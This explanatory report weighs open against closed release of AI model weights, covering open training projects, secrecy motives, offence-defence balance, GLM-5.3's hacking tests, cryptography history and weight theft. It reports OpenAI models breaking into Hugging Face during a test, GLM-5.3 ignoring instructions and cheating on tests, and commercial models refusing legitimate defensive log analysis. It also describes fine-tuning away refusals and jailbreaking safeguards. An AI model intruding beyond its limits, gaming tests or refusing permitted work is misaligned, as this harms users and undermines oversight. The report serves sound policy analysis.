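Another difference is that some users of an AI model don't want it repaired. Repairs to ordinary software can be slow to spread too. After Heartbleed, the hundred most popular websites installed the fix within 48 hours, while less popular ones took longer. But the owners of those sites wanted the fix, because the flaw put them in danger. Users have the same reason to want a fix for an AI model that gives them wrong medical advice. If a model helps its users attack other people, the developer can publish a safer version, but the attackers, who most need to install it, will prefer the old one.

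### What open training projects have achieved

Several groups have tried to build language models in the open anyway. BLOOM's many contributors divided up the data, the tests and the legal work much as Benkler describes, but the training ran on 384 chips in one French public supercomputer. BLOOM was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years older. BLOOM's licence prohibited certain harmful uses, so it did not meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria.

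The Allen Institute's OLMo series is open in a different sense. The institute releases even the intermediate versions of each model, so outsiders can study how it developed, but staff and close collaborators do most of the work. The paper on the first OLMo has about 40 authors.

Marin is closer to open development, since outsiders can propose experiments as well as comment on the team's. Its 32-billion-weight model, finished in October 2025, repeatedly became unstable during training. The team eventually changed the design partway through and publicly explained what had gone wrong. Later projects can learn from that explanation, which they couldn't do if the work were secret. But the team could repair the run only by continuing it, using chips from Google.

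Other projects try to solve the equipment problem by spreading training over many sites. Normally the chips must exchange huge amounts of data after every step, which is impractical over the internet. For INTELLECT-1, in 2024, the company Prime Intellect had each site train its own copy of the model for about 100 steps before averaging the changes. Thirty organisations and individuals supplied computing power from three continents. In March 2026, Covenant-72B used a similar method with participants who could join and leave without permission. The project scored their contributions automatically to filter out bad ones, which is the sort of low-effort checking Benkler's third condition requires. The resulting model was roughly as good as the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023.

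As a rule of thumb, the computation needed to train a model is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). The table uses this estimate to compare these projects with large models whose developers published both numbers.

| Model | Who supplied the work or computing power | Weights | Training tokens | Computation compared with a leading model |
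| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (2022) | Over 1,000 researchers; French public supercomputer | 176 billion | 366 billion | 15% of Google's PaLM (2022) |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 30 suppliers of computing power | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2% of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Core team and volunteers; Google chips | 32 billion | About 6.4 trillion | 3% of Llama 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Mainly institute staff and collaborators | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 3% of Llama 3.1 |
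| Covenant-72B (2026) | Open to anyone with suitable chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1% of Llama 3.1 |

The last three comparisons understate the gap, because Llama 3.1 was already more than a year old and the leading closed developers no longer publish these numbers. Computation is also an imperfect measure of quality. Open projects have kept learning even as they have fallen further behind in scale. Olmo 3 used only about three times as much computation as BLOOM but is a far better model, thanks to better data and methods, many of them published.

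Covenant-72B is the most interesting result for Benkler's theory, since it suggests that strangers can pool equipment as well as labour. It used nearly eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. But participants still needed expensive data-centre chips, so the project opened training to more organisations but not to gnumdk. The projects that came closest to the frontier had a patron, such as the French state or Google. Konwinski's proposed research commons would also depend on patrons, on a much larger scale.

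### Danger, cost or competition

Open projects therefore lack money and chips more than goodwill. But cost alone does not explain why companies that can afford to train frontier models keep them closed, because publishing a model's weights is cheap compared with training it.

Companies once had good commercial reasons to be open. In 2017, Bostrom noted that able young researchers preferred employers who let them publish, since publications built their reputations. Open research also helped a company keep up with other people's discoveries, and because copying an idea takes time, its inventor could still profit from a head start. All of these incentives could change once the secrets became valuable enough.

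In January 2016, a month after OpenAI was founded to share AI's benefits widely, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, responded to the essay *Should AI Be Open?* in an email. He agreed that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing helped with recruitment for the time being. Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

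The email is fairly good evidence that concern about danger was a real motive, because OpenAI had no product to protect in 2016. It also shows that OpenAI's openness was partly a way to attract staff. Money soon became more pressing, and by the end of 2018 Musk told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service in 2020, saying that selling access would pay for research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that the company could respond to misuse more easily. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, design, data and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected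 that to change.

Other companies became less open too. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers also said the company had blocked papers that might embarrass it. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though its compilers changed the questions between the two years. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised in 2026 was also aimed at competitors, and let the company quietly give worse answers to people training competing systems.

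Statements about motives are weak evidence, because a company that closes its models for profit has every reason to mention danger. Commey offers a more precise way to think about the problem. In his model, a private laboratory chooses the release policy that maximises

*U* = *π* − *χJ*

where *π* is its profit, *J* is the expected harm to society, with later harm counting for less, and *χ* is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account. A company with *χ* = 0 cares only about profit. It may still close a dangerous model, because selling access pays better than giving the model away. A company with *χ* = 1 might make exactly the same choice. Observers can learn about *χ* only from cases in which profit and safety point in different directions.

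Some of the information that AI companies withhold would help competitors but would hardly help a criminal, such as GPT-4's size or a paper showing that a company's product is worse than a rival's. Competition explains this secrecy better than danger does. Danger is also an unlikely reason for withholding GPT-3. When OpenAI released the weights of the much stronger gpt-oss in August 2025, it had still not released those of GPT-3, which was five years old. Competition may not have been the reason either, since OpenAI may have seen no demand for the weights or worried about lawsuits over the training data. Fear of copyright claims, which is separate from both danger and competition, could explain much of the silence about data.

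However, restraint that costs a company money is easier to explain by concern about harm than by self-interest. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although many others would presumably have paid for it. Sharing safety tools with competitors is also easier to explain by concern about harm, but it is weaker evidence because it costs little money and helps a company's reputation.

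Changes in a company's competitive position can also help show why it withholds model weights. If the reason is danger, the company should become more closed as its models become more capable, whether it is ahead or behind. If the reason is competition, it should release weights while it is catching up and stop once it leads. Companies that were behind, including Meta and several Chinese developers, have released most of the strongest open-weight models. The open-weight Kimi K3 is far more capable than GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private, so capability cannot be the only factor.

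Even these tests have a limit, because secrecy for safety can look the same to an outsider as secrecy for profit. By Bostrom's argument about racing, a company that cares about safety might hide its model's size because the information would help careless competitors catch up. Companies could make their motives easier to judge by giving a reason for each thing they withhold and saying what would end the secrecy, as the kernel's developers do when they set an end date for an embargo. For example, a company that feared misuse could promise to publish a method once others had made it common knowledge, and outsiders could check whether it did.

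## Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

A company that withholds a model for fear of misuse assumes that publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. Computer security specialists often assume the opposite about software flaws, and AI researchers borrowed their ideas in 2019 to argue about GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for warning a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. A graduate who helped publish a copy of GPT-2 objected that such delays often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison held. They worked out which conditions make it safe to publish a software flaw, then considered whether AI research meets them.

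### A software flaw and a virus

Publishing knowledge makes attackers more dangerous only if they can use it and would not have obtained it otherwise. A state with excellent researchers may discover it alone, and someone who cannot follow the paper gains nothing. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". Which people these are depends on what a project publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, code helps people who could not have written it, and model weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

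Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much they gain also depends on how many people start looking for a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. The table applies these questions to two very different discoveries.

| Question | A flaw in a program | A way to make a virus more dangerous |
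| --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Less often, because it takes a scientific discovery |
| Can they use it? | Sometimes at once, with ready-made attack code | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine |
| How long does the defence take? | Days or weeks | Often years |
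| How does it reach people? | Automatic updates, or a change to one website | Factories, clinics and willing patients |

The same publication policy can be sensible for a software flaw and reckless for a virus, as some invented figures show. If an attacker needs three days to exploit a published flaw and the software's owners need ten to write and install a patch, the attacker has a week to do harm. A short embargo can remove most of that week, because the patch is ready when the flaw becomes public. If an attacker needs one year to produce a virus and society needs four to develop and distribute a vaccine, the dangerous period lasts three years, and an embargo would have to keep the secret for about that long among everyone working on the vaccine. Publication would be easier to defend if doctors could develop an effective treatment quickly.

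Some knowledge hardly helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium for nuclear weapons does not help anyone build a better bunker. Other weaknesses can be fixed, but the fix is too expensive to spread. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the system in each building.

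Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it exploits people's ordinary habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software can sometimes detect a fake, but attackers can train their systems to evade detection, and screening telephone calls might mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so their conclusion alone is not a reason to keep research secret.

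The main worries in 2026 are hacking and biology. A model that finds software flaws should be better for defenders than one that fakes voices, because owners can patch their code. But releasing a flaw-finding model differs from publishing one flaw, since no single patch removes the danger and the model can be used to search other programs. Defenders gain if they search their own software first and repair what they find. People with old equipment that nobody updates can only lose. For biology, the disadvantages in the table's last column still apply. The same weights may therefore help defenders more in one field and attackers more in another.

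### How much does one release add?

To judge marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, one has to decide what to compare the release with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare open models with closed models and with existing technology, such as web search, and consider only intentional misuse. They propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk:

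1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how great the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could develop new defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

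Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, since attackers and defenders both had automated tools already, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. There were already victims, and anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

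The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024. It rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not change the balance dramatically. Both assumptions need rechecking with each generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method covers only known dangers and does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

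Closed models have since become part of the existing risk. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected state spies, criminals and political activists used Claude models in cyberattacks between December 2025 and August 2026. An open model gives less additional help to attackers who can already use a closed one this way. But Anthropic could see what these users were doing and stop them, although some had already stolen large amounts of data. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or stop the use of copies that other people run.

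A more basic objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that small increases can add up. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous best did. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but after eight releases the attacker's chance of success has more than doubled. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing.

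Marginal risk is still useful despite the objection, because withholding a model may achieve little if an equally capable one is already public. But a developer should also assess absolute risk, meaning how much harm people could do with the model, whatever else is available. A limit on absolute risk would stop developers at the same point whether they reached it in many small steps or one large one.

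### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. So they tried to modify gpt-oss as such an attacker would.

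The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

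The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

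The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk being caught.

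According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. The company released the original model's weights and kept the altered versions private.

This test was much more demanding than counting refusals. It may even have overstated the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. But their training data were limited, and an attacker with better tools might have drawn more harmful capability from the model. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real task, and answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial reason to release it.

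The result does not apply to later models. OpenAI had already treated another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They also accepted the objection that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a big jump in any one release.

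### Tests of newer open models

The evidence on biology is hard to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. Tests of a model's safeguards do not settle the matter either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well the open-weight GLM-5.2 resisted prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can bypass them anyway. Such tests also measure what a model will answer rather than how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

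Hacking is easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn real flaws into working attacks. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's test, higher than GLM-5.2. But a good score can overstate what an attacker could do with a model, because it includes credit for steps along the way. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

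In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Open models can make up for some of that by being cheap. Commey cites the institute's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices let both sides try more often. But defenders must also check what they find, then write and install repairs, and a cheaper model doesn't remove that work.

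### The Hugging Face incident

The most quoted example of an open model helping defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. According to Commey, who draws on both companies' accounts, Hugging Face's security team had records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and had to work out what had happened and which login credentials were affected.

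The team first sent the records to leading commercial models through their developers' online services, but the models refused to analyse them. Hugging Face, which did not name the developers, thought that the safeguards had misclassified evidence of an attack as an attempt to carry one out. The team then completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. This also avoided sending the records to an outside AI company.

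A single case is enough to show that safeguards on closed models can block urgent defensive work, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do that work instead. The case also supports the claim that some defenders need a model they can run privately.

This one case cannot show how often this happens. Nobody gave the same records to several models under controlled conditions, so it is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed or whether another closed model would have agreed to help. The case also does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research model that ran with reduced safeguards and was not available to outsiders. The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

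The incident is also only weak evidence for releasing the most powerful models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough, even though better closed models existed. A closed developer could meet some of this need by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them in an emergency, as Commey suggests. Hugging Face recommended that online services keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a tested model of their own in reserve. A small hospital could do this only if it had the machines and staff to run the model.

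### GLM-5.3: two weeks' notice

GLM-5.2 had already performed about as well as leading American models in two outside security evaluations, and it cost roughly half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, then trained the model's successor specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

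Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company considered the model so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. They quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

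Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). They included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Chinese universities and security companies took part in the tests, and *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the flaws as verified. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, but Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Axios also credits the total to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all.

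GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% when Z.ai tested it on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find known flaws. Anthropic's closed model, Mythos 5, had scored slightly lower, at 83.8%. Z.ai ran the GLM-5.3 test itself, using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and allowing one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The model was still less successful at turning flaws into attacks than at finding them. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score but below the best American models that Z.ai tested.

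Z.ai presented the release as helping defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

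The flaws are good evidence that the model can help defenders, but weak evidence for publishing its weights. Z.ai and its partners reported them while the weights were still private, and maintainers can use a scanning service without having a copy of the model. Publishing the weights helps defenders only by letting other people find and repair flaws afterwards. Two weeks is also a short time to deal with the flaws already reported. Linux distributors normally keep a single flaw secret for at most that long, and here overworked maintainers had to handle many at once.

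Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 29 September, when Anthropic published a critical report. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarised the two models as close in ability. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

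Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had already argued that open weights may pose a greater risk of this kind. But other organisations' assessments support its view of the model's abilities. CAISI had described GLM-5.3 on 17 September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI also ranked it first among open models, though six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

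The figures on safeguards need careful reading, because even perfect refusals would not have stopped a skilled attacker, who could remove them by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Safeguards matter more against casual attackers, who might give up if the model refused. In Commey's analysis, weak safeguards are worth having when the harm they prevent from casual misuse outweighs the harm they do by obstructing legitimate work. The Hugging Face team's experience shows that they can obstruct such work. Z.ai's plan to reserve sensitive functions for verified users could work on the company's own service but not on copies of the weights.

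More independent tests followed in October. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it reached some answers by cheating. This makes the model less dependable for both attackers and defenders, and high scores harder to trust. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

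These tests measure what the model can do, not how many attacks or repairs have resulted. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found a real attack, in which someone used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. That was before the public could download GLM-5.3's weights. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to check flaws found with AI and pass them to defenders. It had begun sorting reports, but the announcement included no count of repaired flaws.

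Counting attacks will be harder than counting repairs. Anthropic may find evidence in its own records when a criminal uses Claude, but Z.ai has none when a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. A low number of known attacks would therefore be less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Repairs are easier to trace, at least in open-source software, because maintainers publish their fixes and often record who reported the flaw.

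## Does withholding delay the people it is meant to delay?

When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, it delayed everyone who wanted them and had no comparable model. It did not delay an intelligence agency that had a good hacking model of its own. Withholding delays people who have no substitute, meaning another way to get a comparable capability, and they may not be the people the developer is worried about. The British and American governments made similar attempts with cryptography, trying for thirty years and in several ways to keep strong encryption from spreading. Enough of the secrets have since come out to compare the dates.

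### What secrecy bought in cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key first, for instance by sending a courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this step was unnecessary in principle. A recipient could publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different one secret for decoding them. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found, respectively, a practical way to do this in 1973 and a way for two strangers to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997.

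Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in November 1976, together with what was essentially Williamson's method. The following spring, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method and later protected much of the trade on the internet. GCHQ's lead was nearly seven years for the idea, about three and a half for Cocks's method and under three for Williamson's. As far as anyone knows, the Americans made these discoveries without a leak. The secrecy delayed banks and other businesses, which had the most use for public keys. It is still unclear whether it delayed any foreign intelligence agency. GCHQ itself made little use of the discoveries, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

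Another secret lasted much longer, about 16 years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing DES, which became the US government's standard cipher, discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency already knew about it and asked IBM not to publish. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it only around 1990. Few people outside governments studied how to break ciphers in 1974, so hardly anyone was in a position to find it. By contrast, several well-funded companies are working on the same problems in frontier AI.

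Pressure on academic authors achieved much less, delaying some of them and their readers by weeks or months. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing research on cryptography might break weapons export laws. Hellman still spoke at the association's conference that October. He also presented his students' papers for them, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. The MIT group stopped mailing out its RSA paper for a few months. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but after protests it withdrew the order within about two months. That year the Justice Department also advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing was unconstitutional.

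From 1981, researchers could send papers to the NSA for voluntary review before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them, and researchers who ignored the scheme faced no penalty. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a cipher design by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone who had received a copy passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The scheme could delay only people willing to cooperate, so it could not delay hostile governments.

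Export limits on encryption had more effect. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could easily export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one by trying them on spare computers for eight days. Anyone abroad who wanted better encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

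The limits mostly delayed people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. This helped the NSA by keeping much ordinary foreign traffic easy to read for most of a decade, but it did little against careful spies or criminals. The weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using encryption left over from the 40-bit era, even for American visitors.

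Cryptographers came to prefer public designs for a different reason. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system, so that only the key had to be secret. Soldiers can change a key in minutes, but a design is in every machine that uses it, and sooner or later somebody takes one apart. If a design can safely be public, outsiders may as well check it. In 1997 the American standards agency, NIST, invited submissions for a successor to DES, and researchers from around the world spent two years attacking the 15 candidates. They broke one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

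Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for publishing the design of a safeguard, which ought to work even when attackers understand it. People sometimes apply the principle to AI as a reason to publish everything, but it doesn't cover model weights. Publishing AES gives an enemy almost nothing, because the keys stay secret. A model that can break into computers has no separate key, so whoever has the weights has the capability. The export limits are the closer comparison for weights.

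### How far open models trail closed ones

If another developer will publish a comparable model anyway, withholding a model gains at most the time until that release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that time for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open model with the closed models that did about as well, then compared their release dates.

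The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the 8 hardest to experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. The institute also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One attack involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model almost seven months older. In the institute's tests of models from January to September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

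The open models were also cheaper, both on the long simulated attacks and on short tasks. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

These figures have limits, most of which the institute points out. It used only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The study covered only hacking. The comparison models came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, so a four-month lag behind February's models did not mean that open developers would match April's by August.

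The US government's tests, reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gave a similar result for hacking and a longer lag overall. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a public set of school mathematics problems, but they scored 42% and 80% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train for public tests, even by accident, so the private test is probably better evidence.

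| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short hacking tasks (July) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks (July) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking (July) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability (July) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
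| AISI, new simulated networks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the lag has broadly held while open models have become much more capable. The two models did about equally well on three new networks with stronger security, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had said in October that it deliberately reduced this model's hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

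The last comparison suggests that the vetted organisations with access to Mythos 5 had about five months before anyone with enough computing power could download something similar. GLM-5.3 had already come close to Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it, sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected competitors to need.

Closed models were improving so fast that a lag of a few months meant a large difference in ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2% in the July test where Kimi K3 scored 32%. Those months are valuable to a defender who can use the better model. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, so a developer that first keeps a model entirely to itself may gain more time than the measured lag.

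### Ways round a closed model

Some adversaries may not have to wait for a public release, because someone, not necessarily a spy, might steal the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A year later, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese companies. The public cases probably understate the problem, since a state that stole a frontier model's weights would be unlikely to announce it.

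How hard it is to steal a model's weights depends on who is trying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
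| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

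Nevo and colleagues thought developers could not reach level 5 with existing methods and would need help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated states. A company at about level 3 can therefore protect its weights from criminals more reliably than from the governments that worry Amodei most. Higher levels also make staff's work harder, because fewer people can access the weights and each use requires more checks.

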